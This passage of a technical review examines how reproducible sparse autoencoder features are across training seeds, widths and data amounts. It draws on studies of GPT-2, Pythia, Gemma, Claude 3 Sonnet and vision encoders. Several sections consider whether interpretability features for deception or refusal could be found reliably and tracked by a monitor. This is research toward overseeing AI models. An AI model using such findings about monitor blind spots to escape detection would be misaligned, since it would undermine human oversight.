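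Most of the 657 novel features are probably due to the difference in width, not the difference in seed. At equal width, 94% of features match across seeds, so a new seed alone would make only about 6% look novel. The TopK SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared matched far less often, so a low cosine similarity between those SAEs would not show whether a feature was new because of the width or the seed.

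The meaning of "novel" also depends on the model. On Gemma, most of the features that helped had cosines below 0.4, so Leask and colleagues lowered the threshold to that value. An equal blend of six old features has a cosine of 0.41 with each of them, so it would count as a reconstruction feature on Gemma but would easily count as novel on GPT-2. Shi and colleagues point out that the cosines vary continuously, so any threshold separates some features that differ only slightly.

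Each doubling of the width also reduced the GPT-2 error by less than the one before. The first doubling reduced it by 0.50 and the last, from 49,152 to 98,304 features, by 0.07. However, all eight SAEs were trained on the same 300 million tokens, so the widest may have been undertrained.

### Training an SAE on another SAE's features

If wide SAEs merge concepts, it should be possible to separate the merged features. Leask and colleagues did this with a second SAE, called a meta-SAE. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs instead of on a language model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

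The decompositions often make sense. A feature for Albert Einstein decomposes into parts for science and scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system decomposes into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

To check this on a larger sample, Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the parts belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of a narrow SAE trained directly on GPT-2. When they replaced each of the meta-SAE's directions with the closest one from an ordinary SAE of similar width and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Much of an "Einstein" feature in a wide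 SAE is therefore a sum of features that a narrow SAE already has.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. What distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists could be in the remaining 45%. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, so its parts may depend on its own seed and width. Shi and colleagues add that the experiment used only decoder weights and did not test activations or interventions on the model. It therefore shows that many SAE features can be divided, but not whether GPT-2 represents Einstein as a single unit or as a combination of parts.

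Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a complete list of features that cannot be divided further. The narrow SAEs missed some features, and many features in the wide ones were combinations of simpler features. They recommend trying several widths and keeping whichever works best for the task.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known large-scale example of varying dictionary width is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They linked some of the features to lying and deception.

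The larger SAEs both split existing features and added new concepts. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Near these features, the two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake features with no equivalent in the smallest.

Even the largest SAE lacked features for some things Claude knew. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To see which concepts got their own features, they took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The SAEs usually had features for the common names but not for the rare ones.

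The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting a feature was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The shares of silent features that Templeton and colleagues report give these approximate thresholds:

| Features in the SAE | Silent | Live | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
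| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with about a billion live features, over 80 times as many as the largest SAE had. If 65% of the features were silent again, the SAE would need almost 3 billion in total. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the training text must grow in proportion to the number of features, which here means over 80 times as much text.

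The definition of a live feature becomes unreliable at these frequencies. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of firing in a sample of 10 million, so it would almost always count as silent. Even a feature that fires once in 12 million tokens would count as silent in over 40% of such samples. Some of the "silent" features in the largest SAE may therefore have been working features for rare concepts, and applying the rule to a much larger SAE would require a larger sample.

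It is also uncertain whether the rule applies to safety features. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express, but a model can deceive without any word for deception appearing in the text. They also couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in Claude's training data or in the SAE's mattered, because the two were very similar. If the frequency in the SAE's data matters, an SAE trained mostly on web pages might lack a refusal feature because its training data contained few refusals.

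### Wide and nested dictionaries since then

Later work suggests that width alone will not make an SAE complete. Shi and colleagues report a formula that other researchers fitted to SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. For a width of F features, the unexplained share of the variance was

0.186 + 2.708 × F^(−0.317)

The formula gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million, and it never goes below 18.6%, however wide the SAE. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the tested widths and may not apply to other methods. Wide SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones, so the additional features did not remove the difficult cases.

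Wider SAEs are not reliably more useful. Leask and colleagues tested how well a single feature could classify text, for example by sentiment or language, and found that the effect of width varied by dataset. Wider SAEs tended to do worse in a test of removing one concept without disturbing others. But Shi and colleagues reported that wider SAEs were better at recovering the board state from models trained on board games.

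Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep the broad features while adding narrow ones. Their Matryoshka SAE nests several dictionaries inside one another. The largest version for Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 features. Training required the first 2,048 features to reconstruct the activations on their own, as well as the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

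This penalizes absorption. In the example of the word "short", suppose the "starts with S" feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature is not. If the broad feature fires, the smallest dictionary misses only t, and its squared error is 1. If the broad feature does not fire because a later feature has absorbed it, the smallest dictionary misses both s and t, and its squared error is 2. A narrow feature can still absorb a broad one when both belong to the smallest dictionary, because neither then has to reconstruct the input without the other.

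On the first-letter test, with 40 active features per token, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The nested SAE needed one feature per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words and names. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. A nested SAE with 25,000 features also had separate features for these names, but its general feature still covered female words and names without gaps.

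Bussmann and colleagues compared nested SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. Almost all measures of the nested SAEs stayed stable or improved with width, while other architectures often got worse. The nested SAEs took about 50% longer to train and had slightly worse reconstruction, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%.

These results suggest that absorption is more a product of the training objective than an unavoidable limit of SAEs. They don't establish that the model itself uses the nested features. Shi and colleagues point out that nesting builds in a hierarchy whether or not the model uses one. The sizes of the inner dictionaries are also another arbitrary choice that could affect which features appear.

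### Why a missing feature does not show a missing concept

The London boroughs are the clearest case, because Claude could name all of them. Part of the gap may be due to the search method. For each borough, Templeton and colleagues looked at the five most active features on the last token of its name, and a person judged whether their automatic labels specifically mentioned it. This method would have missed a relevant feature that ranked sixth or had a vague label.

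An SAE can also represent a concept without having a separate feature for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, though neither feature's label would mention the city.

In a wide SAE, general concepts may seem to be missing. The SAE with nine coloured shapes has no feature for blue, but three of its directions include "blue", and summing the activations of those three features would detect it perfectly. Similarly, a wide SAE might have separate features for lying in a negotiation and lying about a mistake, but none for deception in general. Someone looking for a match to a narrow SAE's "deception" feature could find nothing above 0.7 and wrongly conclude that the concept had gone.

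A linear probe can check for this because it is a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled activations, regardless of how an SAE divides them. Chanin and colleagues trained probes for first letters, and none of the Gemma Scope SAEs had features that matched the probes on average. The probe classified "short" as a word starting with S when the SAE's feature did not activate. Training a probe for deception would require reliable examples of a model deceiving and not deceiving. Even a successful probe would show only that the activations contain the information, since a model may not use everything that a probe can detect.

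## Ninety-six autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2

A feature with no match in a second SAE may be missing from nearly every SAE, or only from that one. To tell these cases apart, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature recurred across them. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. All were trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

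### Estimating a reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues picked one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. A feature reappears in another SAE if any decoder direction there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own direction. The feature's reappearance probability, p, is the chance that it reappears in a newly trained SAE. They estimated p as the fraction of the 95 SAEs in which the feature reappeared.

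A feature counts as stable if this estimate is at least 0.95 and as unstable if it is at most 0.05. A stable feature therefore reappears in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs, and an unstable one in at most 4.

Training 96 SAEs may seem excessive, but a few seeds prove surprisingly little. A feature with p = 0.7 has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of returning in five SAEs out of five. To find the lowest p that is still compatible with five returns, we can solve p⁵ = 0.05, which gives 0.55. Below that value, five returns out of five would be less than 5% likely. Similar calculations give 95% lower bounds for other results:

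| SAEs in which the feature returned | Lower bound for p |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.69 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |
| 91 of 95 | 0.91 |
| 95 of 95 | 0.97 |

Likewise, a feature missing from all eight other SAEs in the nine-seed Pythia experiment could still have a 0.31 probability of reappearing.

These bounds treat each feature separately. Someone who already knows that most features in a dictionary are stable can reasonably be more confident after seeing a feature return five times. But the bounds account only for variation in the starting weights, so a feature with p close to 1 might still disappear if the SAE were trained on different text.

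### How many features were stable

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The other 38%, more than 6,000 features, fell in between, and their reappearance probability must have averaged about 0.6 to produce the overall mean. In a separate comparison of models and layers, Gerasimov and colleagues report 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and width, so the shares could easily be off by several percentage points.

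The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
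| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about as many active features as the TopK SAE, the ReLU SAE had almost no unstable features, but it left 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. Worse reconstruction does not account for all of its stability. A ReLU SAE that explained nearly as much variance as TopK still had far fewer unstable features (0.6% versus 5.3%), but it needed almost three times as many active features (91 versus 32). JumpReLU looks like a better compromise. It explained 90.2% of the variance with about a third as many unstable features as TopK and only 13 more active features per token.

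Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training of TopK SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell quickly at first, reached 10% at one billion tokens, and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising slowly at the end. Undertraining may therefore explain many of the intermediate features, but probably not most of the unstable ones.

Every language model tested had both stable and unstable features. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10, and at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B it was 0.5%. Dictionary width had no consistent effect. Quadrupling the width cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. So Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap declines with width on Pythia may not hold for other models.

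### Why these figures are higher than 42% and 30%

The average reappearance probability of 75% is the GPT-2 figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%, because it is the share of one SAE's features that an average second SAE also contains. The 52% figure is stricter because a feature must appear in nearly all of the other 95 SAEs to count as stable.

Most of the gap probably comes from the definition of a match, because Paulo and Belrose compared encoder rows as well as decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* applied both kinds of definition to the same SAEs. For SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, 48% of features had a match by decoder direction, but only 1.7% met the strict definition. On Pythia-70m, the figures were under 10% and under 2%. The definition can therefore matter a great deal, but the ratio between the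 two figures varies too much from one case to the other to give a conversion rule.

Other differences between the studies are harder to assess. The 42% came from SAEs on a feedforward output and the 75% from SAEs on the residual stream. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, with the same model size and width (32,768 features) as the SAEs behind the 42%. At layer 7, 57% of those features were stable, so the average overlap must have been at least 54%. The choice of language model therefore can't be the main reason for the gap. A strict count on the 96 GPT-2 SAEs would show how much of the gap is due to the definition.

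### Removing stable and unstable features

To compare how much the two groups matter, Gerasimov and colleagues zeroed random subsets of features. They measured how much variance the SAE still explained and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the resulting reconstruction replaced its activations.

Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To make the comparison fair, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. This more than compensated for the difference in frequency, because four average unstable features together fire about 1.6 times as often as one average stable feature. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions.

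One possible reason is that SAE training minimises squared error. If a direction has little effect on that error, training only weakly constrains it, so it can vary between runs. Its small contribution would then cause the instability, and would be weak evidence of whether the language model uses the direction. But some of the less stable directions do help the reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from pooled stable features and briefly trained them, some of those features became less stable.

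The damage is also an average over ordinary web text, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens can barely change the average loss, even if it determines what the model writes when it fires.

### Spelling and phrases

Unstable features tend to respond to the form of a word, while stable ones tend to respond to its role or meaning. For example, one unstable feature is labeled "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and one stable feature is labeled "reflexive pronouns and words referring to oneself or others".

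Gerasimov and colleagues checked this pattern by counting words in the labels with detection scores above 0.7. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the shares were 4% and 32%. After seeing 100 examples marked as stable or unstable, the language model GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 new features from their labels alone. Half of the new features were stable.

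A feature with a label about spelling is still more likely to be stable than unstable, because stable features are much more common. The count covered 6,547 stable and 1,020 unstable features, so the percentages work out to roughly 740 stable and 400 unstable features with "substring" in the label. For "phrase", the numbers are about 2,100 and 40.

The labels may make the contrast look larger than it is. A language model that finds no common meaning in a set of passages may describe their spelling instead, so some of the "substring" labels could belong to features that nobody has understood. Stable features were also easier to label, and perfect detection scores were 4.5 times as common among them as among unstable features. But a good label did not guarantee stability, since all 1,020 unstable features in the count had scores above 0.7.

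### The subspace that unstable features share

An individual unstable feature almost never reappears, but unstable features are more predictable as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues computed the effective rank of the decoder directions of stable and unstable features, which is roughly the number of dimensions the directions spread over. Directions spread evenly over all of GPT-2's 768 dimensions have an effective rank of 768, and directions in a plane have at most 2. For equal numbers of features, the stable ones had an effective rank of about 620, and the unstable ones had 450 to 500, depending on the exact cut-off.

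Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether unstable features from different seeds lie in the same subspace. They calculated the few directions that best summarised the unstable features of one SAE, and found that these also summarised the unstable features of the others well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their decoder directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for flagging every feature.

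So different seeds appear to divide the same region of activation space in different ways. The classifier and the smaller subspaces are better evidence of a shared region than the 450-dimensional subspaces, which would overlap considerably by chance. On average, a random subspace with 450 of the 768 dimensions would capture 59% of the squared length of any set of directions.

If a "deception" feature turned out to be unstable, the subspace would also be too large for a monitor to simply track instead, because it spans more than half of all dimensions.

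### The plane in the artificial data

The artificial data with 80 ordinary directions and 20 in a shared plane was meant to show how a group of features can be unstable while their subspace recurs. Each activation was the unweighted sum of eight randomly chosen directions, so about half contained two or more from the plane. Any direction in a plane is a weighted sum of any two others that are not parallel, so an SAE can rebuild the same activation using different pairs of directions in the plane.

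Song and colleagues discuss the spark condition, which excludes such cases. It requires that no two combinations of at most k features produce the same activation. If two SAEs satisfy it and perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset with k active features, their features are provably the same apart from order and length. Three features whose directions lie in one plane violate the condition when k is at least 2.

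Even without such planes, the theorem uses too many activations for its guarantee to apply to a real SAE. It uses k × C(F, k)² activations, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from F. For the GPT-2 SAEs, with F = 16,384 and k = 64, this is about 10³⁶³. Fewer activations may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The directions in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, and rotation within the plane cannot fully explain this. If a second SAE had 20 features at random angles in the plane, the chance that none came within 46 degrees of a given direction would be only 0.3%, so almost every feature would count as matched at the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. The SAEs must have learned only a few features in the plane, or features that pointed partly out of it. Either would fit the fact that they only partly recovered the plane.

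The reconstruction errors still contained information about the true directions. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations in which only one unstable feature was active and added that feature's contribution to the SAE's error. Ideally, the sum is exactly one of the 20 true directions. They grouped these vectors into 20 clusters and replaced the unstable features with the cluster centres, which were much closer to the true directions. This worked only because they knew there were 20 true directions. Fixing the new directions in place and retraining the encoder did not improve the reconstruction.

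GPT-2's unstable features spread over hundreds of dimensions, compared with two in the artificial data. Real concepts also differ in frequency and strength and often occur together. The artificial data therefore cannot show how many of GPT-2's unstable features belong to a low-dimensional group.

### A GPT-2 with random weights

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2. They call this a dead-salmon control, after a 2009 experiment recounted in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and the standard analysis indicated brain activity related to emotions. Similarly, an interpretability method is suspect if it finds meaningful features in a network that has learned nothing.

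Labels failed this test because some of the random GPT-2's features still scored well. Heap found the same problem in the Pythia models. In the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, although the gap was clearer in the smallest models. However, features in the random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

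In the random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds. A random network still preserves some regularities of its input, such as which words are common, but these alone were not enough to produce stable features.

But random weights are an easy case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparisons with partly trained models and models with random weights in only some blocks. These comparisons could show which stable features depend on what the model learned late in training or in a particular layer.

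In the conference abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The random GPT-2 supports using stability as a null check, because an SAE with hardly any stable features would be a warning sign. The case for using it to decide which individual features to trust is weaker, because a stable feature may track something the model represents but doesn't use, and the model may use a subspace that unstable features belong to.

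### Predicting stability from a single SAE

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single SAE which features are stable. They trained three SAEs with 8,192 features on the middle layer of Pythia-70m. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and they left out features with only one match.

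This is a much looser definition of "stable". Returning two times out of two only shows that p is above 0.22. A feature with p = 0.75 would count as stable 56% of the time and as unstable 6%. But the predictions improved slightly when Lim and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds.

Their classifier used six statistics for each feature:

- how often it fires
- how strongly it fires
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it
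- the length of its encoder row
- its encoder bias
- its average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, which they call neighbour crowding

AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, and guessing gives 0.5. With 64 active features per token, a classifier using all six statistics had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 using firing frequency alone. Neighbour crowding was the best single predictor, at 0.82.

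Features with close neighbours were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every seed would find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for rotation, as on the circle. The activations of matched features also agreed most closely in the most crowded regions, with a median correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated. This suggests that features in crowded regions were not simply being matched to the wrong neighbours. Perhaps crowded regions represent concepts important enough for every SAE to devote several features to them.

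Unstable features can be far apart even though they share a smaller subspace, because that subspace still has 450 dimensions.

The classifier also worked on other models. On Pythia-160M it reached 0.85, almost as good as one trained on that model. On GPT-2 it reached 0.77, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range. Without this step it scored 0.41, worse than guessing. Someone with a single SAE could use such a classifier as a quick first check. However, even in the original setting it ranks the unstable feature above the stable one in about 13% of pairs, so it can't establish that a particular feature is stable.

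With 256 active features per token, only 3.4% of features were stable, compared with 64% at 64 active features and 56% at 128. About 69% of the features never fired, but even among those that fired often enough to test, only 16% were stable. This is an extreme setting, because Pythia-70m's activations have only 512 dimensions. The spark condition requires any 2k directions to be linearly independent, where k is the number of active features per token, so it can't hold if k is more than half the number of dimensions. A k of 256 is at this limit, which may partly explain the low stability.

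### What to expect of a safety feature

Neither Gerasimov and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues singled out a feature for deception, refusal or any other safety concept, and nobody had trained GPT-2 or the Pythia models to refuse requests. Any prediction about such features is therefore an extrapolation.

A feature for an abstract concept should be more likely to be stable than one for a spelling pattern. In GPT-2, stable features with "phrase" in the label outnumbered unstable ones by about 50 to 1. But a safety concept may also be rare, and unstable features fired less often than stable ones. Frequency only weakly predicted stability in Lim and colleagues' experiment, so abstractness might matter more, though it is unclear whether this holds for very rare concepts. Even GPT-2's unstable features fired about once in 560 tokens on average, while a concept had to appear roughly once in a million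 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own feature in the smallest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet. A reasonable guess is that a "deception" feature would be more stable than a spelling feature of the same frequency, but less stable than a common grammatical one.

If it turned out to be unstable, the masking experiment would not be a good reason to ignore it, because that experiment measured only average effects on web text.

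Retraining the SAE is more informative about a particular feature than any of these averages. If 20 new SAEs all contained a feature with the same direction, we could be 95% confident that the feature has at least a 0.86 probability of reappearing in a new SAE.

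## Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features with the same decoder direction can fire on different tokens if their encoder rows or biases differ. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature fires also depends on the rest of the dictionary, because only the k strongest features stay active. Two features with identical weights can therefore fire on different tokens if the other features in their dictionaries differ.

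### How much two similar features can differ

A difference in bias alone can push the mismatch between two features above Li's limit of 0.25. Suppose two features have the same encoder row and decoder direction, but biases of −0.2 and −0.5. Three tokens have components of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 along the encoder row. The first feature fires at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the second at 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The squared differences add up to 0.19 and the first feature's squared activations to 0.66, so the mismatch is 0.19/0.66, or 0.29.

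Li calls this mismatch the layer error:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

As before, c is the cosine between the two features' directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations, and r is the second feature's relative strength. In the example, c is 1, ρ is 0.955 and r is 0.508.

More often, both cosines are slightly below 1. If both are 0.9 and the features are equally strong, the layer error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, which is too high to pass. Equally strong features pass only if the product of the two cosines is at least 0.875. Even if their activations are identical, their directions must therefore be within 29 degrees of each other, while the usual matching threshold of 0.7 allows about 46 degrees.

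On the circle from the first section, turning the four features by 20 degrees gives c = 0.94, ρ = 0.94 and a layer error of 0.23, so each turned feature can still replace the original. Turning them by 45 degrees gives c = 0.71, ρ = 0.76 and a layer error of 0.93. The match's direction still passes the 0.7 threshold, but the match is almost useless as a replacement, since removing nothing would give an error of 1.

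### Ablating a feature and its match

Li tested how often matched features have the same effect in two vision encoders, networks that turn an image into one vector per small patch. The encoders were DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP, trained on images paired with text. For each of three combinations of model, layer and SAE width, Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and matched every sampled feature by decoder direction to one in each of the other four SAEs. This gave 2,560 pairs per combination.

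For each pair, Li removed the first feature's contribution at its layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the encoder's output changed on 500 held-out images. Li then did the same for the match, separately. The output error compares the two changes:

‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

Both terms are summed over all the images and vectors in the output. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first. For example, a match that changes the output in the same direction but half as strongly only just passes.

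| Setting | Active features per token | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 552 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

The shares barely changed on 500 new images. They depend somewhat on the limit. For DINOv2 layer 6, the share would be 7.5% with a limit of 0.1 and 16% with a limit of 0.5.

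Some features passed far more reliably than others. If every feature at DINOv2 layer 6 had the same 12% chance of passing with each of its four matches, we would expect fewer than one of the 640 to pass with all four. In fact, 50 did, and they account for about two-thirds of all passes in that setting.

In the main control, Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Li also shuffled the matches so that each feature got another feature's partner, and none of the 4,608 pairs passed. These results rule out the possibility that removing almost any feature changes the output in about the same way. However, both controls are easy, because an unrelated direction has a low cosine with the original and therefore a layer error close to 1 or above. In two settings, Li tried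 a somewhat harder control, using SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, so that their directions reflect the layer. One of 5,120 pairs passed.

Li chose the limit of 0.25, the random-direction control and the random-vector control before measuring the three settings, and added the shuffled matches, the layer error and the alternative limits afterwards. The main result therefore does not depend on choices Li made after seeing the data, but the evidence for the layer error as a predictor is weaker.

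### What the 0.7 threshold missed

Every pair that passed in the three settings had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. Of the pairs above 0.7 on both measures, 59% passed at DINOv2 layer 6, 79% in SigLIP and 89% at DINOv2 layer 11. This strict definition therefore excluded only pairs that failed, but 11% to 41% of the pairs it accepted also failed.

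A stricter threshold predicts the outcome much better. On a separate development setting, Li fitted a rule that requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. In the three main settings, the rule was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs. A decoder cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of only 16 degrees and, at equal strength, allows an activation cosine as low as 0.91.

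The layer error did better still and was wrong for 23 to 34 pairs. This suggests that so few pairs passed at DINOv2 layer 6 mainly because the features already added different vectors at the layer where Li removed them, not because of the later layers. But the later layers can matter. For one pair at DINOv2 layer 11, the layer error was 0.18 and the output error was 0.45, and the disagreement held up on a third, previously unused set of images. Anyone who needs a particular intervention to carry over should therefore compare its effects on the output directly.

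A feature without a good match might have been split among several features in the second SAE. To check this, Li tried to rebuild each feature's contribution by adding features from the second SAE one at a time, up to a maximum of eight. Only 5 of the 3,814 pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or below passed this way. For 92% of the 3,814, no feature brought the total closer to the original contribution. With a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, 17 pairs passed.

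This is good evidence against simple splitting, because a narrower feature that covered half of the original's activity would have reduced the error. It does not rule out rotation. In the example of the circle turned by 45 degrees, even the best weighted sum of the new features has a layer error of about 0.43, although the two full SAEs reconstruct every activation equally well.

In Li's small sample, similar labels did not guarantee similar effects either. Li named a feature after an object category, such as a type of animal, if that object accounted for at least half of the feature's activity. More than nine in ten features got no name, so Li could not make the planned comparison. When both features in a pair had names, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed.

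### Good performance without the same features

A second SAE may perform just as well overall even if the effects of individual features often fail to carry over. Ghosh and colleagues measured performance partly by loss recovered. This score is 1 if the language model predicts the next token as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from the original activations, and 0 if it does no better than with the activations set to zero.

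For the four BatchTopK configurations on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored between 0.979 and 0.987, while the reference SAEs, trained on 500 million, scored between 0.987 and 0.992. But in the BatchTopK comparison reported earlier, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. On Qwen3-8B, a larger language model, the share rose from 1% to 18%.

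Much of the gap comes from features that were only moderately similar. On Qwen3-8B with 50 million tokens, 73% of the BatchTopK features matched at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. By Li's formula, the lower thresholds are far too loose to establish equivalence, because at a decoder cosine of 0.5 the layer error is at least 0.75, even if the two features have identical activations and the second is scaled to minimize the error.

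Features matched with moderate similarity can also have quite different labels. In a Gemma-2-2B example with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the SAE trained on less data responds to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its match in the reference SAE responds to mathematical expressions, code and lists. The encoder and decoder matchings both paired these two features, so agreement between the matchings does not ensure that paired features respond to similar text.

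Two SAEs might both contain enough features to remove a concept, even if few of their individual features match. One benchmark removes 20 features related to a concept to try to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation. The BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million Gemma tokens scored 0.33 to 0.35, while the reference SAEs scored 0.20 to 0.35. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with four pairs of SAEs could easily miss a real difference.

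That would be encouraging for someone who wants to suppress a behaviour and does not care which features achieve it, although similar benchmark scores do not show that the two interventions have the same side effects. Results varied more in a test of unlearning, which suppresses features to remove knowledge of a chosen subject. One JumpReLU configuration with about 65,000 features scored 0.04 after 5 million tokens and 0.31 after 500 million.

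### Why a low loss does not settle the features

The theorem by Ghosh and colleagues requires a single best set of features, a condition they call identifiability. All SAEs with the lowest possible loss must have the same encoder and decoder directions, though the features may be numbered differently. Any SAE whose features differ from these by more than a given amount must have a loss that is higher by at least some minimum amount.

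The size of the minimum penalty matters because no real SAE reaches the best possible loss exactly. Suppose any SAE with noticeably different features has a loss at least 0.01 above the best. Then an SAE within 0.005 of the best must have nearly the right features. If the minimum penalty is only 0.0001, a loss within 0.005 of the best is almost no evidence that the features are right. On the circle, every rotation is equally good, so the penalty is zero.

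The theorem assumes such a penalty without estimating its size for a real model. It also applies in the limit of infinite data, so it does not establish how many tokens are enough.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports an even larger gap across seeds. It compares each stability score with the score random dictionaries would get. With limited compute and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was within 1.5% of the random baseline. Without that baseline, a reader could mistake this similarity for partial agreement.

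### What carries over to language models

Li's formula also holds for SAEs trained on language models, but the range of 12% to 70% does not apply to them, so it is not a valid estimate for "deception" or "refusal" features.

Li trained SAEs with at most 6,144 features on 4,000 images. For DINOv2, these images gave about a million vectors, which training reused roughly 80 times. The language-model SAEs in earlier sections were mostly wider and were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. More data might have raised Li's shares. On the other hand, Li used ReLU SAEs, which tend to agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do.

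The three vision settings also differ in too many ways to give a general rule. The share that passed fell as the number of active features per token rose, but the model, layer and width changed as well. At DINOv2 layer 6, an average of 552 features were active on vectors with 768 dimensions. The spark condition can't hold when the number of active features exceeds half the number of dimensions, which is 384 here, so this setting may be unusually unfavourable.

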